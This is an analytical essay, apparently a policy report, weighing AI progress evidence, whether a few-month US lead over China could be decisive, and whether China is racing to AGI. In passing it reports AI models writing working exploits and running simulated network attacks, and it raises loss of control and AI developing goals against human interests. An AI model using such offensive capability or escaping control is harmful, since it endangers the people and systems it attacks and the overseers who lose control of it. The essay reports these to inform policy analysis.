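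In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. For the length of task that a model can finish with 80 percent reliability, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times what OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times what Google's implied. On Naam's central estimate, OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

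Naam had to convert general benchmark scores into time horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the gap is also visible without conversion. The best public models succeed half the time on METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks from its own researchers. Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than the charts imply. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which makes this harder to accept, although Naam's comparison starts in June and uses the stricter standard of reliability.

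METR spent three months inside Anthropic studying whether AI's help speeds up AI research as a whole. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

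Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

OpenAI has published more open evidence, in the form of data on how well 13 of its models predict code they have not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years. However, the code comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a company could improve the score by training on more code like it without improving its models equally at everything else.

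### Freelance projects and mathematics

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests paid work more directly. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

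That rise counts against the view that AI would keep failing at commercial work while it passed tests. But a freelance project has a brief and a clear end, which many jobs lack. A client who doesn't know in advance which 41 percent of projects will turn out well must also check all of them and pay someone to redo the rest.

The most dramatic results are in mathematics. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize. These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

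Solving a famous open problem is a hard test of reasoning, but someone else has already decided that the problem is worth solving and what would count as a solution. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

### Forecasts by Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil

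Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

Patel accepts Ord's point but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a new concept can be worth more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why. An AI that can try thousands of combinations of existing ideas would therefore be very useful to them. Patel cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

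This depends on having a reliable way to tell which models are better. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a measure that models cannot game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. His examples are reasonable, but METR's experiment gives Wu some support, because the models failed to design a useful test of AI, which is the kind of work she described.

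In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether recursive self-improvement will soon cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration of AI progress. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that such self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's figure at around 20 percent, though in the discussion Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over three years.

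Erdil doubts that better software alone could sustain the acceleration. Researchers also need data and chips to run experiments. If the supply of both is roughly fixed, AI systems would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use them, and he thinks the evidence that they could is too weak to justify high confidence.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |
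| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's median forecast is 2040, but he also gives roughly a one-in-five chance of drastic change within about three years. Quoting only the median can therefore mislead readers into thinking he sees no danger for a decade.

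According to Patel, the two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. The product formula for threat estimates supports this. With everything else equal, raising the probability from 20 to 50 percent multiplies the threat estimate by two and a half, while raising it from Analyst B's 5 percent to Analyst A's 60 multiplies it by twelve. An official who shares Erdil's view therefore can't dismiss a rival's AI program because of timing alone, as Analyst B almost could.

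### Why the same results leave people apart

People disagree partly about which measure most resembles the work that matters. Patel thinks AI research is like mathematics, with many goals that a computer can check. Naam thinks the record inside OpenAI and Google is a better guide because it includes the mess of real work. Most of these results fit both views because AI is uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Patel says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still expects superintelligence soon, because he thinks AI needs to excel only at AI research first and will then quickly acquire the other abilities.

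They also disagree about adoption. Patel is forecasting what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and governments to take decades to reorganize around it, so both forecasts could be right. Individual programmers have adopted AI quickly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but more recent ones speed them up. METR can no longer measure the effect reliably with its original experiment, partly because some developers declined to participate or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. As Narayanan argued, a company does not necessarily get faster when its programmers do.

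Definitions account for more of the disagreement than the dates suggest. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The survey is out of date as a forecast, but it shows how much the wording matters. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50 percent for machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 likewise refer to different events, because an AI could match every expert at desk work while people still did most physical work.

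### Observations that should change minds

Another doubling of METR's time horizon would not settle much, since Patel expects it and Narayanan could accept it. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He will deserve credit if he is right, but the result would hardly surprise Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence by then.

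None of these people has agreed to the tests in the table, but each test follows from what they have argued.

| View | What should weaken it | By the end of |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon automate AI research | People still lead most research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress is no faster than in 2026 | 2028 |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely | A company's models improve several times faster without a matching increase in chips | 2028 |
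| AI will take decades to spread | AI does whole jobs at many ordinary companies, or an army puts a new model into general use within months of its release | 2029 |

The first deadline gives Patel the couple of years he asked for. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A deadline of 2027 would be less informative, because Kokotajlo gives full automation that year only slightly better than even odds, so he would not have been badly wrong if it didn't happen by then.

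Bayes' rule shows how much the first test should change each analyst's estimate. Suppose both analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that AI will lead most AI research by the end of 2028 if transformative AI is coming by 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If humans still lead the research, Analyst A's probability of transformative AI by 2030 should fall from 60 to 25 percent. If AI leads it, Analyst B's probability should rise from 5 to about 30 percent. B would still think transformative AI was unlikely by 2030, but would estimate the threat to be about six times as high as before.

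Erdil doubts there will be an intelligence explosion mainly because faster progress may require more chips, so the test is whether a company can speed up its progress without adding any. If its rate of progress increased fivefold with the same chips, that reason for doubt would be gone, but if it doubled both its chips and its rate of progress, that would show only that more chips help.

Narayanan and Kapoor, and Ding, already expect impressive models, so they would need to see change in ordinary companies or armed forces before concluding that transformative AI is near. Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new military capability in weeks is a useful test, because Ding's history of electricity implies that adoption would take much longer. Slow adoption by 2029 would count against Anthropic's claim, but not against Patel's forecast of what AI will be able to do. The tests avoid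 the word AGI, so people who find the term too vague can use them too.

The first two tests depend on information that only the companies have. Naam called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the strongest evidence of its acceleration. Mowshowitz was glad the company had given METR access at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers. If it keeps such details secret through 2028, officials in Washington may not know whether people still lead its research, and would know even less about a laboratory in China.

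## Would a short lead be decisive?

Analyst A puts the chance that a lead would be decisive at 50 percent, and Analyst B puts it at 10 percent. They could still agree exactly on the size of the lead, because the importance of a few months depends on what can happen in that time.

### How large the gap is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index from Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a quoted lag is hard to interpret without its date.

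The lag reflects publishing policies as well as differences between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the leading American models, so an open model's lag does not by itself show how far behind its country is.

Results differ on other tests. When the model launched in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it was already ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on a different Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for hacking, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a hacking lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?*,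 a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could make the true gap larger or smaller. If Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 private for five months before selling it, and Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro private for one month before publishing it, the true lag would be about six months instead of 64 days. If Moonshot instead kept its model private two months longer than Anthropic did, there would be almost no lag.

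A published model can also be weaker than the one its developer has. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the parameters, an account that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusually frank. Alex Stamos suspected that Chinese developers had far better models in private. Moonshot's account supports the more modest claim that one developer had a private model that was better at writing exploits.

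### What a few months are worth

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 times as long as the follower can (2^(3/3.6)). METR's estimate comes mostly from software tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at hacking. Lyptus Research put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

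| Lag | Leader's advantage if task length doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 3.0 times |

If the best American model can handle 27-hour tasks, a model three months behind can handle 15-hour tasks, and one 6.5 months behind can handle tasks of nearly 8 hours.

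A skeptic can call a short lead trivial, because a follower can compensate by dividing a long task into shorter ones, trying more often, waiting or spending more. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Five times the budget therefore had about the same effect as a 6.5-month lead at the faster doubling time. Chinese models are often cheap enough to run with larger token budgets. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the leader can increase its budget too, and American companies have more chips to do it with.

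Someone who thinks a short lead could be decisive can answer that some tasks are worth nothing until they are finished. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A real attacker who stalled there would not control the network, so a small difference in ability could separate a failed attack from a successful one. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than its shorter tests because it has only a few of them and no one defends the simulated networks.

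### What would make a lead last

The larger disagreement is about whether a lead of a few months would grow. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies, one of which starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Imitation and other forces narrow the gap between the two economies. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

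With a three-month head start, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower in 46 percent of the simulations in which investment adjusted quickly and 39 percent of those in which it adjusted slowly. A 24-month head start raised these shares only to 62 and 58 percent. The length of the head start therefore mattered less in this model than what happened afterward.

Sytsma does not offer these percentages as forecasts, and they are not the probability that a lead would be decisive. They depend heavily on one number, which determines whether a technological lead shrinks by itself or reinforces itself, as it might if AI automated AI research. Sytsma drew that number evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes the lead self-reinforcing. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead, and they produced 1,942 of the 2,024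 hundredfold gaps. Such a gap appeared in roughly 78 percent of the simulations with a self-reinforcing lead and 5 percent of those without one.

An analyst could accept the rest of the model but assign a different probability to self-reinforcement. At 60 percent, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 49 percent, and at 6 percent it is about 10 percent. Analysts A and B started with almost exactly those figures, so a disagreement about automated research is enough to explain their disagreement about leads.

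The model probably exaggerates the advantage of a short lead. It assumes that AGI can replace human labor completely and that nobody loses control of it. The top of the range for self-reinforcement also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but a follower three months behind might automate its own soon afterward. Even with self-reinforcement, the hundredfold gap took an average of about ten years to appear.

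Even with ten years to respond, followers in the model often fail if they act late. Sytsma tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer, then tries to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcement, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. This is the best argument for acting before anyone knows whether a lead is decisive, though only people who already think self-reinforcement is fairly likely will find it persuasive.

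**Scarce computing power** could preserve a lead even if research stayed slow. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers, far longer than the lag between models. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing K3's parameters lets other companies run the model on their own chips but doesn't give Moonshot the chips to train a successor.

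This makes an American lead more likely to last than a Chinese one of the same length. But the estimate of the Chinese threat should fall by less than the full difference. If China did reach transformative AI first, one likely reason is that it had already overcome the chip shortage that would otherwise shorten its lead.

Secrecy would help a leader that kept its best model for its own researchers, since rivals can't copy the outputs of a model they can't use. But the company would give up sales and whatever it could learn from customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training on user feedback as an area where closed laboratories could dominate. A secret also loses much of its value once rivals know that something works, as OpenAI found when DeepSeek reproduced o1's methods.

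**Using the lead against rivals** is the most direct way to make it permanent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that hacking could cripple much of an adversary's military. If such an attack also disabled the rival's laboratories, a three-month lead would only need to last until the attack ended. But the rival's hacking tools would be only three months behind, and it might strike first, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. No one has shown that either attack would work.

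### What would wear it away

Copying a model's outputs, the distillation that Mowshowitz suspects in GLM-5.2, can keep a follower close but can't put it ahead, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release something. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks. Perpetual catch-up is enough to prevent a decisive advantage unless something irreversible happens during the months of lag, such as the leader automating research or attacking.

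Theft could eliminate a lead overnight, even if the developer never released the model. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI in case China builds it first, which makes sense only if doing so could undo a lead. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. If it could run only a tenth as many copies as the developer, it would have the same technology but get much less use from it. Published research also spreads methods, more slowly than theft does but legally and to everyone.

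Slow adoption can even reverse a lead. Suppose American agencies get a model three months before Chinese agencies but take 24 months to put it into use, while the Chinese take 18. China would then be using the technology three months before the United States. The title of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, suggests this might be plausible.

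If a lead erodes, the rival can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning that Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, interpreted as an admission that governments can no longer restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

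### Five routes from AGI to national power

A country with better AI would still have to turn it into power over other countries. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, written for CNAS, proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. CNAS calls the approach "informed speculation" and attaches no probabilities, but the list helps show which routes could work within a few months.

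**Economic growth** is the most familiar way a lead could become decisive, since a richer country can buy more chips and weapons. That growth stalls if AGI costs more than the workers it would replace, or if firms adopt it slowly. It also takes years to produce a large gap. Sytsma's hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percent a year relative to the follower's. Even at that rate, three months of extra growth would make the leader only about 6 percent richer.

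**Influence over information** would come from running the systems that people around the world use to find answers and form opinions. A short technical lead matters least here, because users often accept a slightly worse model if it is cheap, and anyone can run an open model. CNAS also advises Washington to offer other countries AGI that leaves them free to make their own choices, presumably because some would not want to depend on either power.

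A lead of a few months is most likely to matter if it brings new military capabilities. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the usual candidates in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*: a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy, sensors that reveal where its nuclear weapons are, and machines that outthink its soldiers. Any of these would give a state a great advantage, but the center argues that they would not remove the obstacles to turning military strength into political results, and might make some of those obstacles worse. For example, a state that could destroy an army might still be unable to govern the country it had defeated.

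Recent experience suggests smaller advantages. Scharre (2026) thinks drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of long lead it had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He describes the conflict with Iran as the country's first experience of a new kind of war, in which cheap technology lets weaker opponents do more damage. This experience is good evidence about drones and today's AI, but weaker evidence about a disarming cyberattack, which nobody has carried out and which a small group might use once before anyone could copy it.

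**Loss of control** could change the balance of power by harming the leader, the follower or both. A lead doesn't protect against it, and may increase the danger if the leader hurries. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, minerals and alliances. The question applies equally to China. If developers can contain their systems, loss of control won't change the balance of power, and the other four routes matter more.

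**Political effects at home** could help or hurt the country in the lead. AGI might make its government richer and more popular, or it might put so many people out of work that the government had to restrict it. CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects on society. The country that gets AGI first would face these problems first, and its rival could learn from its mistakes.

Of the five routes, the military one could plausibly turn a three-month lead into a decisive advantage before the follower caught up. The economic route could do so only if automated research made the lead grow, and the other three could not plausibly do so. Someone who doubts both the military and economic routes should think a short lead very unlikely to be decisive, however soon AGI arrives.

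### Evidence that would tell the two views apart

If a lead compounds, the lag measured in months should grow. A growing difference in task length would not show this, since faster progress in both countries would also produce it. So far the lag at release has not grown steadily. By Raschka's method it was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But on the other benchmarks used in the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so even the direction of the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks.

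A change in pace also takes time to show up in the measured lag. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Suppose all the leading American companies doubled their pace and Chinese companies, three months behind, did not. The measured lag would stay the same for the first three months, because the Chinese companies would still be matching models from before the acceleration. After a year it would be 7.5 months. If open models are still about three months behind at the end of 2027, either the American acceleration has faded or Chinese companies have found a way to share in it. Either would be evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, unless the American companies had stopped releasing their best models.

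The hacking abilities that appeared in April offer a quicker test of whether leads last. AISI found some of the largest jumps it had ever seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would match them. If open models take much longer than the usual four to seven months, leads may last in the skill that matters most to the military route. A model would be a poor subject for this test if its developer had removed some of its hacking skill, as Moonshot did.

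A lasting lead would show up in hardware even if model scores were close. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast countries put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware and how much developers learn from use. If income from AI let American companies add computing power faster than China could build chip factories, their lead could last even while Chinese models scored nearly as well. If Chinese chip production caught up, American companies would have little left to sustain a lead of a few months in models.

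AISI could also measure the value of a three-month lead directly by adding defenders to its simulated networks, then giving the attackers the newest model and the defenders one three months older. If the defenders usually held out, that would be a strong reason to doubt that a short lead could disarm a major power. If they usually lost, Analyst B's 10 percent would look too low.

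## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

Analysts A and B both gave a 30 percent chance that the rival would be first. That figure depends on how good Chinese AI is and on whether anyone in China is trying to build AGI before the Americans do. People who read the same documents disagree about the second question. In 2025, The Wire China published *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* within weeks of the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

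The question is hard to answer partly because "China" can mean the government or the companies. The founders of several leading Chinese laboratories say plainly that they want AGI, but the government has written very little about AGI and a great deal about putting AI to use.

### What the government has asked for

China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with uses ranging from smart farm machinery to care for the elderly. The cabinet wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it set no target for AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described the goal as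 integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The actual target is easier to meet because the devices include AI-powered phones, computers and cars.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, sets national priorities up to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, but only half a sentence is about general AI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, officials promise to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, reproduces the Chinese sentence, which has a word for "exploring" but none for "actively", so the translation makes the planners sound more eager than the original does.

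In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer suggests two reasons for the plan's cautious wording. Officials may doubt that scaling up current models is the only route to general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. A commentary from the Chinese business publication Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

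Chinese leaders can be cautious about AGI and still care about AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is by far the technology they care about most. But he said Xi Jinping sees it as helping a huge number of industries.

A government racing to AGI would probably also gather its best chips in a few places. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imagined debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a skeptic. The skeptic pointed out that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small and often idle data centers. One industry ministry program that listed AGI as a focus aimed for data centers of just 1,024 chips. The believer answered that export controls had left China without the advanced chips to build large clusters.

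The Five-Year Plan weakens the skeptic's argument somewhat. It includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", standards for pooling computing resources, and national monitoring and scheduling of computing power. One stated purpose is to make computing cheaper for small companies, which is very different from concentrating it on one huge training run. Still, a government that can schedule computing power nationwide could concentrate it more easily later.

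China's low AI spending, like its scattered chips, is some evidence that it isn't trying to reach AGI first. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Those figures are old, but in September 2026 VandeHei still put Chinese investment at a fraction of America's. Low spending is weaker evidence about intentions than it looks, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend money on.

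### What the laboratories and institutes want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as the company's ultimate goal in early 2025, and by September had changed that goal to superintelligence. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

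Chinese ambitions have since grown more specific. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026) wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Chinese AI companies may want AGI without trying to reach it first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier for taking their AGI ambitions seriously, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and hope to build on that work. If he is right, China is less likely to reach AGI first, but an American lead is also less likely to last.

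The best evidence of state involvement comes from two research institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed BIGAI's founding in 2020. In a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) described the institutes as national programs "with the open ambition to achieve AGI" and noted that the United States had no named program of its own. SCSP recommended several "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, and options for destroying or disrupting AGI systems that a rival turned against the United States.

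*The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) describes an interview that BIGAI's head, Song-Chun Zhu, gave to a state-run news outlet that same month. Zhu called it a misconception that general AI is simply big data, big computing and large models. He thought Americans promoted that idea partly to discourage other countries, and he urged China to pursue AI that does many tasks with little data. BIGAI shows that parts of the Chinese state have supported AGI research for years, but its head does not want to compete in the way that SCSP had in mind. Counting Chinese chips would miss the threat from BIGAI if Zhu is right about the science, but BIGAI poses little threat if he is wrong.

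The Jamestown Foundation makes a broader case. It cites a 2023 plan in which Beijing's city government called for pooling computing power and exploring new paths to AGI, a similar program in Shanghai, and Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity". It also argues, fairly, that using AI widely and building better AI support each other, so a focus on applications doesn't prove that China has given up on AGI. But Jamestown treats the State Council's targets for smart devices and agents as targets for "applied AGI", a definition so loose that almost any AI policy would count. It also takes Wu's remarks about superintelligence as a sign of what the Party-state believes. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* warns that such remarks often reflect an executive's personal views rather than the company's.

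### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term in these documents is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". According to a translator's note to Yuan's article, Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. If that is the meaning here, a promise to explore paths to it does not amount to declaring a race to superintelligence.

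William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown's CSET, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Both views come from CSET, which published the translation with the note.

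Both may be right about different writers. Zhu uses the term for a machine that can do unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values, which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. The Politburo seems to have meant something more modest when it stressed developing 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023. ChinaTalk recounts that a *People's Daily* article a couple of months later explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI.

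This ambiguity leads to disagreement even about whether China's policy documents mention AGI. Schaefer calls the 2026 plan the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI, but Jamestown quotes the same Chinese term from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Three months after the 2026 plan came out, Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, wrote that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. His essay appears in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* All three had access to the same documents, so they must disagree about which phrases count as references to AGI.

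Chinese writers also distinguish general AI from superintelligence. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue in *People's Daily*, treats them as separate subjects and notes the enthusiasm for general AI. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they could sincerely want AGI without expecting whoever gets it first to dominate the world.

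### Statements from late 2026

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is consistent with a government interested mainly in using AI. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, covers open development, safety, cultural exchange and global governance. Xi said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. The commentary contains nothing about AGI.

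In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more dramatic warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, jacquesthibs reports. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article may also express only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. A later, milder commentary on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), described AI as improving rapidly and autonomously, with highly uncertain prospects, and insisted on human control.

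ChinaTalk's believer had argued that anyone who fears AGI must think it possible. By that reasoning, the November article is evidence that at least some people in the Party take transformative AI seriously. But fear of losing control is at least as good a reason for restraint as for speed. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account of the meeting gave few details.

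Judgments about another country's beliefs can go out of date quickly. Only two months before the *Qiushi* article, VandeHei had written that China was not alarmed about rogue AI ending humanity and that its leaders worried most about AI turning against the regime.

### How priors fill the gaps

Someone who thinks AGI is near expects a capable rival to have noticed this too, and may take Beijing's silence as concealment. Suppose Analyst A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China has a secret AGI program, and Analyst B thinks there is a 2 percent chance. Both agree that if there is no program, there is a 95 percent chance that officials will say nothing about one. A thinks that officials with a program would keep quiet 90 percent of the time, so silence lowers A's estimate only to 39 percent. B thinks they would keep quiet only 30 percent of the time, so B's estimate falls to 0.6 percent.

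Under A's assumption, Beijing's silence is consistent with a program but isn't evidence for one, because officials with nothing to announce are at least as likely to say nothing. An analyst who grows more worried because Beijing is quiet is therefore making a mistake, unless there was a particular reason to expect a government without a program to speak.

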